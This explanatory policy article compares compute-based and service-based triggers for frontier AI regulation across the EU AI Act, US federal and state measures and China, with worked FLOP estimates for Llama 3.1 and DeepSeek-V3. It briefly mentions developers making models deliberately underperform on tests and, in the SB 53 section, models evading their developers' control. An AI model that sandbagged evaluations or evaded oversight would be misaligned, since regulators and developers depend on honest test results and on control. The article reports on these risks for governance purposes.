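# What triggers frontier AI rules in the EU, the United States and China: training compute or public services

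## What does a training-compute threshold measure, and why use one?

Frontier AI regulation covers the most capable general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The European Union, some US states and China all have binding rules for companies that make or offer these models, but the rules have different triggers. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose "systemic risk", which brings extra duties, once its training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. US rules have mostly set the threshold at 10^26. In China, duties begin when a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Rules based on a count of training operations have a compute trigger, while rules based on the offer of a service to the public, or on the service's social effects,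 have a service trigger.

Lawmakers who want to regulate only some models need a way to choose which ones. In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, lawyers at the firm Cravath, list six possible measures, which are a model's scores on standard tests of ability, its developer's revenue, its number of users, how people use it, its size, and the amount of computation used to train it. They consider training computation a poor measure, but they agree with its defenders that the line has to be clear whatever the measure, because a multi-part qualitative test would leave developers too unsure of where they stand.

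The candidate measures become available at different times. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but test scores are available only once the model exists, and user numbers only after launch. Revenue is available at any time, but it describes the company rather than the model.

### Counting the operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic step, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Training compute is the total number of these steps used to train a model. This total is easily confused with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second. A law-journal article, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP per second would be the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which runs at up to 312 trillion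 FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed. One such chip would need about a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP.

Nobody counts the steps one by one. There are two standard ways to estimate the total, and the fullest account of them comes from Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) that shares a main title and an author, Lennart Heim, with the earlier paper. The first method works from the design of the model:

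training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that it trains on. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. In the forward pass, the model processes the token and makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about four more.

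The calculation is easy for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B because every parameter takes part in processing every token. Meta's paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), gives 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. With those figures, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the same total that Meta reports. The formula leaves out some of the work a model does to relate distant parts of a long text to each other. Erben and colleagues included that work and got 4.06 × 10^25, about 6% more.

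DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released five months later, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for any one token, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). It uses a mixture of experts, a design that splits much of the network into sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them. The idle sub-networks do no arithmetic for that token, so the compute estimate leaves out their parameters. Researchers still follow this convention. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, counts only 13 billion of Trinity Large's 400 billion parameters. Whether the estimate uses active or total parameters determines which side of the EU's threshold DeepSeek-V3 falls on.

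| Model | Parameters counted | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion (active) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3, counted wrongly | 671 billion (all) | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10^25 |

The second method works from the machines:

training compute = chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

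Utilisation is the share of the chip's theoretical speed that the developer gets, typically 20% to 60% for language models, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data. DeepSeek reports 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, or about 10^10 chip-seconds. The H800 is an export version of the H100, with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual 16-bit number format. At typical utilisation, that gives between 2 × 10^24 and 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which fits the figure in the table. But DeepSeek did part of the training in an 8-bit format, at which the chip runs twice as fast. With that peak, the range becomes 4 × 10^24 to 1.2 × 10^25, which includes values on both sides of the EU's threshold. Without a measured utilisation rate, the hardware method can leave a regulator unsure whether a model exceeds the threshold.

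Across 23 models that allowed both estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both and take the geometric mean (their annex says harmonic mean, but the difference is negligible for numbers this close). If only one method is used, they prefer the hardware method because it counts all computation run on the chips and reveals less about the model's design. Errors of this size matter little for most models, since the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart, but they matter a lot for a model near a threshold.

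Deciding which operations to count is harder than adding them up. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run on a huge body of text, and ignore the later tuning, which usually added about 1% and in the largest case they knew of added about 14%. Leaving out tuning makes almost no difference for DeepSeek-V3, where it took 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. It matters more for DeepSeek-R1, the company's reasoning model, where Erben and colleagues put the later stages at about 20% of the total.

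Their own rule is broader and counts an operation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the current state of that model. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing itself, shows why the rule includes the second condition. Choosing a move by searching ahead took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while learning from that move took only about 10^11, so counting only the learning step would have missed more than 99% of the compute. The rule excludes failed experiments and would let a developer skip detailed tracking of minor items that together make up less than 20% of the total.

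### The case for compute

The main argument for a training-compute threshold is that compute tracks capability, though loosely. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and how well it predicts unseen text. The JRC study reproduces a chart of 231 language models in which the larger training runs reach lower error. The link to practical skill is weaker. Compute predicts a model's average score over many tasks fairly well, but its score on any particular task poorly.

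Training compute can also be estimated in advance. Before a large run begins, the developer has to settle the size of the model, the amount of data and the number of chips, which are the inputs to both formulas. Erben and colleagues think a company would normally know one to three weeks ahead that a model will cross a given threshold. A regulator relying on test scores would have to wait for the finished model. Scores also shift with the wording of the questions, and a developer can deliberately train or prompt a model to underperform.

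In principle, outsiders can also check a compute figure, because large runs need thousands of chips in data centres and cloud companies already keep billing records of who used what. In practice, Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU and US regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them.

Finally, compute costs money, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP. That figure is rough. DeepSeek put the cost of its run at $5.6 million for a third as many operations, assuming a rental price of $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and trial runs. A fixed threshold also protects small companies less over time, because the price of computation falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year, according to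 Erben and colleagues. A threshold based on spending would avoid some of this, but regulators would have to decide whether to count salaries and failed experiments.

### The case against, and the replies

DeepSeek-V3 is also the best example for critics of compute thresholds. It took less than a tenth of the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, yet in the developers' own papers it scored higher on two tests of advanced knowledge, with 75.9 against 73.3 on MMLU-Pro and 59.1 against 51.1 on GPQA. The two companies ran their tests separately, so the smaller gap may mean little. Still, the models have roughly equal ability and fall on opposite sides of the 10^25 threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn expect more such cases. They cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that matched standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens, and conclude that better methods may make the existing thresholds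 obsolete.

Defenders of compute thresholds answer that the companies with the most chips can use the better methods too. Developers have tended to put efficiency gains into bigger training runs, and the compute behind notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A threshold can therefore still identify the leading group, provided somebody keeps updating it. This argument fails if the aim is to catch every model that could, for example, help an amateur make a weapon, because that ability will keep appearing in models trained with less compute. Erben and colleagues ask which of the two aims the EU has in mind, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. Heim and Koessler note that efficiency gains give regulators a reason to lower the threshold, to keep catching the same abilities, and a reason to raise it, to avoid burdening the growing number of small developers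 who can reach it.

Reasoning at the time of use is a newer difficulty, and to my mind a more serious one.

Developers now get better answers by letting a trained model work longer on each question, writing out intermediate steps or trying several solutions and choosing among them. Training totals don't include this extra computation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the empirical finding that it can solve problems that larger base models cannot. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) warned early on that the EU's cutoff might miss the real source of capability in reasoning models unless regulators interpreted "cumulative compute" quite broadly. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives an illustrative example in which an ability that takes 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in one that samples repeatedly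 and reasons at length.

Erben and colleagues reply that computation at the time of use happens downstream, often at other companies, and so falls outside a rule aimed at developers. Their rule would count the operations when a developer uses the same techniques during training, as with AlphaGo Zero. The objection still stands, because a regulator cannot tell from the training total what the model will do for a user willing to pay for a hundred attempts. The model has this ability even though users must pay again for every hard question, which limits how widely it can be used.

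Distillation and synthetic data make the total compute uncertain. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek did this with V3, using a model from its R1 series, within those 5,000 chip-hours of tuning. Synthetic data is a broader category that covers any training material a model has generated. It can require compute for up to three steps: training the model that writes it, running that model, and training the new model on the result. Erben and colleagues would count only the third step when the data is reusable, partly because compute for the other two is so hard to determine. A developer may generate ten or a hundred answers for each one it keeps, and a public dataset they mention, UltraFeedback, draws on 17 models, many with undisclosed compute. They acknowledge that their rule fits poorly with recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic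 data generation among the activities that count. The rule also creates a loophole, since a company could use a lot of compute on a teacher model and report only the smaller amount used to train the student.

The last objection is that capability differs from risk. Training compute doesn't measure bias, misuse or the safeguards around a model, so a compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that a threshold could distort development, with companies avoiding compute-heavy designs or stopping training just below the threshold and releasing a more error-prone model. Heim and Koessler see an advantage in the same behaviour, because a developer who cuts compute to escape the rule generally ends up with a less capable, and so less risky, model. That holds unless the developer switches to a more efficient training method.

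Most defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a way to select models for scrutiny, not as a measure of risk. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter". Crossing the threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results should decide what precautions the developer must take. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* takes the same position, and Ansari takes a similar one, considering the thresholds necessary as a pre-screen but not sufficient. On this view, flagging a harmless model is a minor problem because the assessment can clear it, but missing a dangerous one is more serious because it is never assessed. The filter argument therefore depends on the law having another way to bring in models that the threshold misses, and on someone using it.

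## How does the EU's 10^25 presumption work, and who can change it?

Article 51 of the AI Act, which sets out the 10^25 presumption, also lets the European Commission classify a model as posing systemic risk however little compute went into it.

### How Article 51 classifies a model

Under Article 51(1)(a), a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*, text as of 27 July 2026). Article 3 defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the leading models improve, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) confirm that it is not a fixed level of ability.

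Under paragraph 2, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so the Commission doesn't have to test for them. Much of the argument about the threshold arises because the number is fixed while the standard behind it keeps rising.

A model trained with less compute can in principle also meet the standard in paragraph 1(a), but its developer has no clear duty to report it. According to the guidelines, until the Commission adopts benchmarks or other indicators, a developer has to notify only if its model passes 10^25 or if it makes a large modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities.

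Under paragraph 1(b), the Commission may also designate a model that the presumption leaves out if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, reproduces online, lists seven criteria the Commission must consider: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, test results (including how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use), the model's reach in the EU market and its number of registered end-users. The Commission could designate a model like DeepSeek-V3 this way, even though its training compute is only about a third of the threshold.

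Above 10^25, the provider has to show that its model doesn't belong in the category. Below it, the Commission has to make the case for including the model. ("Provider" is the Act's term for whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name.)

### Notification, rebuttal and duties

According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition in paragraph 1(a), or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers should estimate the total before the main training run starts and keep tracking it afterwards, because later training by the same company adds to the model's total. The guidelines allow an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so a developer who honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 could have a true total of 1.04 × 10^25, just over the threshold.

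The guidelines also settle part of the argument about synthetic data by counting the compute a developer uses to generate training data privately, including samples it discards. Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable data of this kind. The guidelines do not count the compute used to train a teacher model for distillation, which leaves that loophole open.

When a provider notifies the Commission, it may argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The most direct argument is that the model is not among the most advanced, which the provider can support with test scores, or with forecast scores if training hasn't finished. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds 10^25. It will not accept the argument that safeguards make the model safe, because it thinks such a model still poses risks that the provider has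 to keep managing.

Filing a rebuttal doesn't suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties end when it informs the provider, and the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially. Erben and colleagues point out that a company notifying before training has to make claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. It may be able to offer little more than comparisons with similar models.

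Providers that the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can instead ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

The extra duties are in Article 55, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page gives the text. Providers have to:

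- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has only been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models itself, require safeguards or a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

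### Reach, the EU's nearest approach to a service trigger

Two of the seven Annex XIII criteria concern users. One is the number of registered end-users, for which the annex sets no threshold. The other is the model's impact on the EU market through its reach, which the Commission must presume to be high once 10,000 or more registered business users based in the EU have access to the model. Unlike a true service trigger, reaching this threshold creates no duties by itself. It settles only one criterion, and the Commission must still weigh the others and issue a decision.

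*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025), a second study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure reach. The measure counts people who interact directly with a model and leaves out those who only see its output, because including them would put almost every internet user within reach of the major models. Companies that offer a model through an app or a programming interface would report each month how many users had sent it more than a set number of requests. The authority would then add up each model's figures across companies. The researchers expect the relevant threshold to be in the millions of users. They reject surveys because people may know they use ChatGPT but seldom know which model answers them.

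Röttger and colleagues are concerned about bias and misinformation. A chatbot that slants its political answers or repeats stereotypes may do little harm in one conversation, but the effect could add up across millions of people, even if the model is not advanced. They think wide use alone could not plausibly cause a catastrophe. They also think the milder harms are almost certainly happening already, whereas experts disagree about how likely the catastrophic ones are.

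The Act only partly supports this idea. Its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, describe systemic risk as increasing with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. But Article 3 defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, which is hard to reconcile with designating a model of ordinary capability because it is popular. Röttger and colleagues consider a reach criterion legally feasible as one factor among several. Some of the duties that come with designation would also be unsuitable, since protecting a model's parameters from theft does not reduce political bias.

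### Two further compute tests

The guidelines contain two compute tests that are not in the Act. Under the first, which is indicative, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This threshold is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose, but an unusually versatile model below the threshold can.

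Providers of general-purpose models have lighter duties, which include keeping technical documentation, informing companies that build on the model, following a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Those who release a model under a free and open licence are exempt from the first two. They lose that exemption if the model poses systemic risk, so crossing 10^25 adds more duties for an open-source developer than for a closed one.

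Under the second test, a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Llama 3.1 405B, that threshold would be about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the compute used for all of DeepSeek-V3's training. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

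The one-third rule can leave a gap just below the main threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is over 10^25, but the first company's own training stayed below that threshold. The second company used less than a third of the original amount, so under the test it isn't a provider. The Commission could still find that the modification changed the model significantly, because the test is only indicative.

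### Models used only inside a company

If a developer trains a model far above the 10^25 threshold but never sells access to it, the Act's provisions support different answers about whether the Act applies.

The definitions favour a developer that keeps its model in-house. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. It isn't clear that a company has supplied a model to anyone if only its own staff use it. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

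Recital 97 supports the regulator's broader reading of the law. It exempts models used for purely internal processes, but the European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 55 also supports the broader reading, since it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. However, a recital can only help interpret the law, not create a duty that the articles lack.

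Under the guidelines, a model counts as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A bank that used a private model to make loan decisions would probably be covered. It is less clear whether an AI developer would be covered if it used an unreleased model to help build its next commercial one. The developer could say that the internal model was useful but not essential, and outsiders would not be well placed to dispute this. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

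The dispute matters less for models awaiting release. The Commission treats the main training run as the start of a model's lifecycle, so a provider planning an EU launch has to notify the Commission and start managing risks well before customers get access.

### How the number can change

Under Article 51(3), the Commission must amend the thresholds, and add benchmarks and indicators, when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It does so by delegated act, a measure that changes limited parts of a law without sending the whole law back through Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. The Commission could use this power to raise or lower 10^25 or to add a test-score threshold beside it, but not to rewrite the definition of high-impact capabilities or the duties in Article 55.

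Article 97 sets the procedure, and the Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XI* page gives the current version. The Commission consults experts from the member states, adopts the act, and then sends it to Parliament and the Council. Either can block the act by objecting within three months, or extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect without a vote in its favour. The Commission holds this power for five years from 1 August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time.

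The EU's other numerical tests are also in the Commission's hands, though some are easier to change than others.

| Test | Where it appears | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP: presumed high-impact capabilities | Article 51(2) | Delegated act |
| 10,000 business users: presumed market impact | Annex XIII | Delegated act |
| 10^23 FLOP: general-purpose model | Guidelines | Commission revises the guidelines |
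| One-third of original compute: new provider | Guidelines | Commission revises the guidelines |

Parliament and the Council could have changed the threshold themselves when they amended the Act in 2026, but they did not. The amending regulation, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, entered into force on 27 July. It changed nothing between Articles 50 and 56, so Articles 51, 52 and 55 stayed as they were. It reissued parts of Article 97 but kept the Commission's power to change the threshold.

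### Should the threshold rise?

The argument for raising the threshold is that 10^25 no longer singles out the most advanced models. In its 2024 answers, the European Commission said that training at that scale cost tens of millions of euros and that only a handful of companies were developing such models. Erben and colleagues cite a later estimate of only $7 million. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they also forecast how many models would exceed the threshold at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026. Across those dates, their lowest bound was 25 models and their highest was 2,007. That range is too wide to give much idea of the actual number, but even 25 is more than they think the regulator should focus on.

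They recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year, with the aim of covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their main reason is that the regulator has limited capacity, which they would rather use on a few new models than on many older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They also considered an automatic rule, such as setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, but developers could then influence it by choosing what to disclose. The case for frequent reviews is strong because, if the largest training runs keep growing four- or five-fold a year, they will be ten times larger in about a year and a half, and the new threshold will be as far behind them as the old one was.

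The chairs of the group that drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, a voluntary way for providers to show compliance, came to a similar view. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, they say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warn that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 within a few years. Each provider may have several models, so their target is not necessarily narrower than 10 to 20 models. They suggest raising the threshold, creating a quick and reliable way to contest the presumption, adopting thresholds based on capability, and having the Commission state that it will enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier.

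France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms, Bertuzzi (2025) reported for the news service MLex in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*.

The argument against a 10^26 threshold is that training has become more efficient. DeepSeek-V3 roughly matched Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute because of efficiency gains. If that ratio held at larger scales, which nobody has shown, a developer using the more efficient methods could stay just below 10^26 and still train a model that would have taken about 10^27 with the older ones. Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains are a reason to lower the threshold, but they would do so only as a last resort because a lower threshold would cover many old models.

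The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match the most advanced models, so a model can drop out of the category as others overtake it, even if it remains just as able to help someone do harm. This wording supports those who want the threshold to move with the most advanced models. Tying the threshold to a fixed level of danger is a reasonable aim, but it would require a different definition.

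A better argument for caution is that a higher threshold would shift the burden of acting from providers to the Commission. A provider with an unremarkable model above 10^25 can try to rebut the presumption. If the threshold moved to 10^26, every model between the two figures would escape the extra duties unless the Commission noticed it and built a case for designating it. That takes staff and technical knowledge, which the chairs found in short supply. They wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people and warned that nobody there was responsible for tracking new developments at the frontier. A higher threshold would save the office work on routine cases, but the office would depend more on its own ability to spot exceptions.

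The Commission has been slow to decide what to do about the compute threshold. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026 and gave work on the systemic-risk criteria a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 in the coming months and that the Commission had still not committed to an update. In late November, the Commission's website still showed 10^25 in the version of the Act dated 27 July. A delegated act adopted in October or November would normally still be open to objection in early December, and 10^25 would apply in the meantime.

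## Which US rules used 10^26, and which are still in force?

Five US measures have set a threshold of 10^26 operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) is the only one that imposes duties today, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| Measure | Trigger | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations, with separate lines for biological models and computing clusters | Report to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |
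| SB 1047, California | 10^26 operations and a training cost above $100 million | Put safeguards in place | Vetoed September 2024 |
| AI diffusion rule | 10^26 operations, closed models only | Get a licence to export the model | Never enforced, rescinded November 2026 |
| SB 53, California | 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety information and report incidents | In force since January 2026 |
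| RAISE Act, New York | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Publish safety information and report incidents | Takes effect January 2027 |

### Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these models mainly by ability. They had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

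A company can't easily tell before training whether a model will meet that definition, so the order set compute thresholds that applied until Commerce wrote its own. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower.

The third threshold required owners to report any cluster in a single data centre with fast internal networking and a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in less than 12 days at full speed, or in about a month at 40% utilisation. The government would therefore have known who owned the machines for a frontier training run even if nobody had announced one.

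Developers had to tell the government about their training plans, their security, who held the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the results of adversarial tests. They didn't need permission to train or release anything. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. It also required Commerce, under separate emergency powers, to propose rules making US cloud companies report foreign customers who trained very large models.

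Commerce proposed permanent reporting rules in September 2024 but never finalized them. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 with Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation also ended the lower threshold for biological models, and none of the later measures in the table restored that threshold.

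### SB 1047 and the cost test

California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if that computation cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill would also have applied to a company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spending more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts.

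The cost test would probably have mattered more than the compute test. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of $7 million for 10^25 operations, and at that price $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26. If the price of computation keeps falling by a factor of 1.35 a year, the same money would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 three years later. A fixed dollar threshold therefore works as a compute threshold that rises as computation gets cheaper, though more slowly than the largest training runs have grown.

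Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, regardless of whether it was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data.

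Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, replied that Newsom had faulted it both for going too far and for not going far enough, and rejected the suggestion that the bill lacked a basis in evidence. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the point about basic functions. He wrote that the bill covered whether a model was safe to release and placed no limits on particular uses afterwards, whereas regulating by function would burden each use.

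Newsom is right about small models, but that is a reason to add a second trigger, as the 2023 order had done for biology, rather than to exempt large models. His argument for regulating models according to where they are used is weaker against this bill. That approach makes sense for a model that screens loan applications, but a model that could help someone build a weapon is dangerous wherever the wrong person can reach it.

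### The AI diffusion rule

The third measure controlled exports and had little to do with the safety of models used in the United States. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), an American company could train a model of any size and offer it to the American public without a licence, but it needed one to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country. The Bureau, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It said it aimed to keep such models, and the chips needed to train them, from China and other countries of concern.

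The control applied to closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce considered training compute a reasonable proxy for performance, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total, according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). The rule also covered weights produced abroad on chips subject to US export controls. Companies headquartered in listed allied countries were exempt if they stored the weights securely, according to the text in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025).

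The rule treated open weights differently because US export law generally does not cover published software and technology. There is little point in guarding a closed model when anyone can download a stronger one, so the threshold could rise with open models. The National Law Review explains that the rule exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than the most advanced published model. If somebody had released an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations, closed models below that figure would have been exempt. A private model built on an open one was controlled only if the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10^25 operations and a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open model.

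No other measure in the table had a compute threshold that adjusted automatically. Automatic adjustment suited an export control because what matters there is what foreigners can already get. A safety law that copied it would loosen its rules for closed models each time a developer published a larger open one.

The rule required companies to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced in a press release that it was rescinding it. According to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by the auditing office that works for Congress, Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had not carried out the rulemaking needed to remove it, so the rule was still legally in effect in May 2026. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

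The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the rescission deleted the export category for model weights. The 10^26 test had been in the regulations for 22 months, and no one had enforced it.

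The new rule still uses computing power, but it is based on the capacity of hardware rather than the compute used to train a model. Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China and certain other countries access to more than a set amount of processing performance. The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100 chips, which at 40% utilisation would take about ten years to perform 10^26 operations. The control therefore starts far below the capacity that a frontier training run needs.

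### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Wiener wrote both bills. The Senate approved the final text of SB 53 29 to 8 and the Assembly 59 to 7, according to Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025).

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the model must also be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A model that only designs proteins would therefore fall outside the law, however much compute its developer used. Newsom had worried about this kind of specialised model in the veto.

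The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification. A developer who trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then adds 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning has therefore exceeded 10^26. Counting later training matters more as developers of reasoning models put a growing share of their compute into it. The count excludes the computation a model uses to answer questions.

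California's law is less clear about what happens when one company modifies another's model. On a literal reading, a small firm that lightly fine-tunes an open model already above 10^26 has a model whose total compute exceeds the threshold, so the firm might count as a frontier developer. The European Commission's one-third test avoids this result but leaves a gap just below the main threshold. California's addition rule has no such gap, but it could cover firms that contributed almost nothing to the model's abilities.

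The law has two tiers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training a frontier model, so a developer can qualify before its training run reaches 10^26. Before making a new frontier model available to others, every frontier developer must publish a report covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk.

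The second tier covers large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. PolicyRisk's *SB 53* notes that this figure includes affiliates' revenue, so a laboratory with no sales of its own qualifies if it belongs to a large technology group. These companies must also publish a "frontier AI framework" explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and they must follow it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the harms covered: deaths or injuries on the scale of 50 people or $1 billion in damage, expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and models that evade their developers' control.

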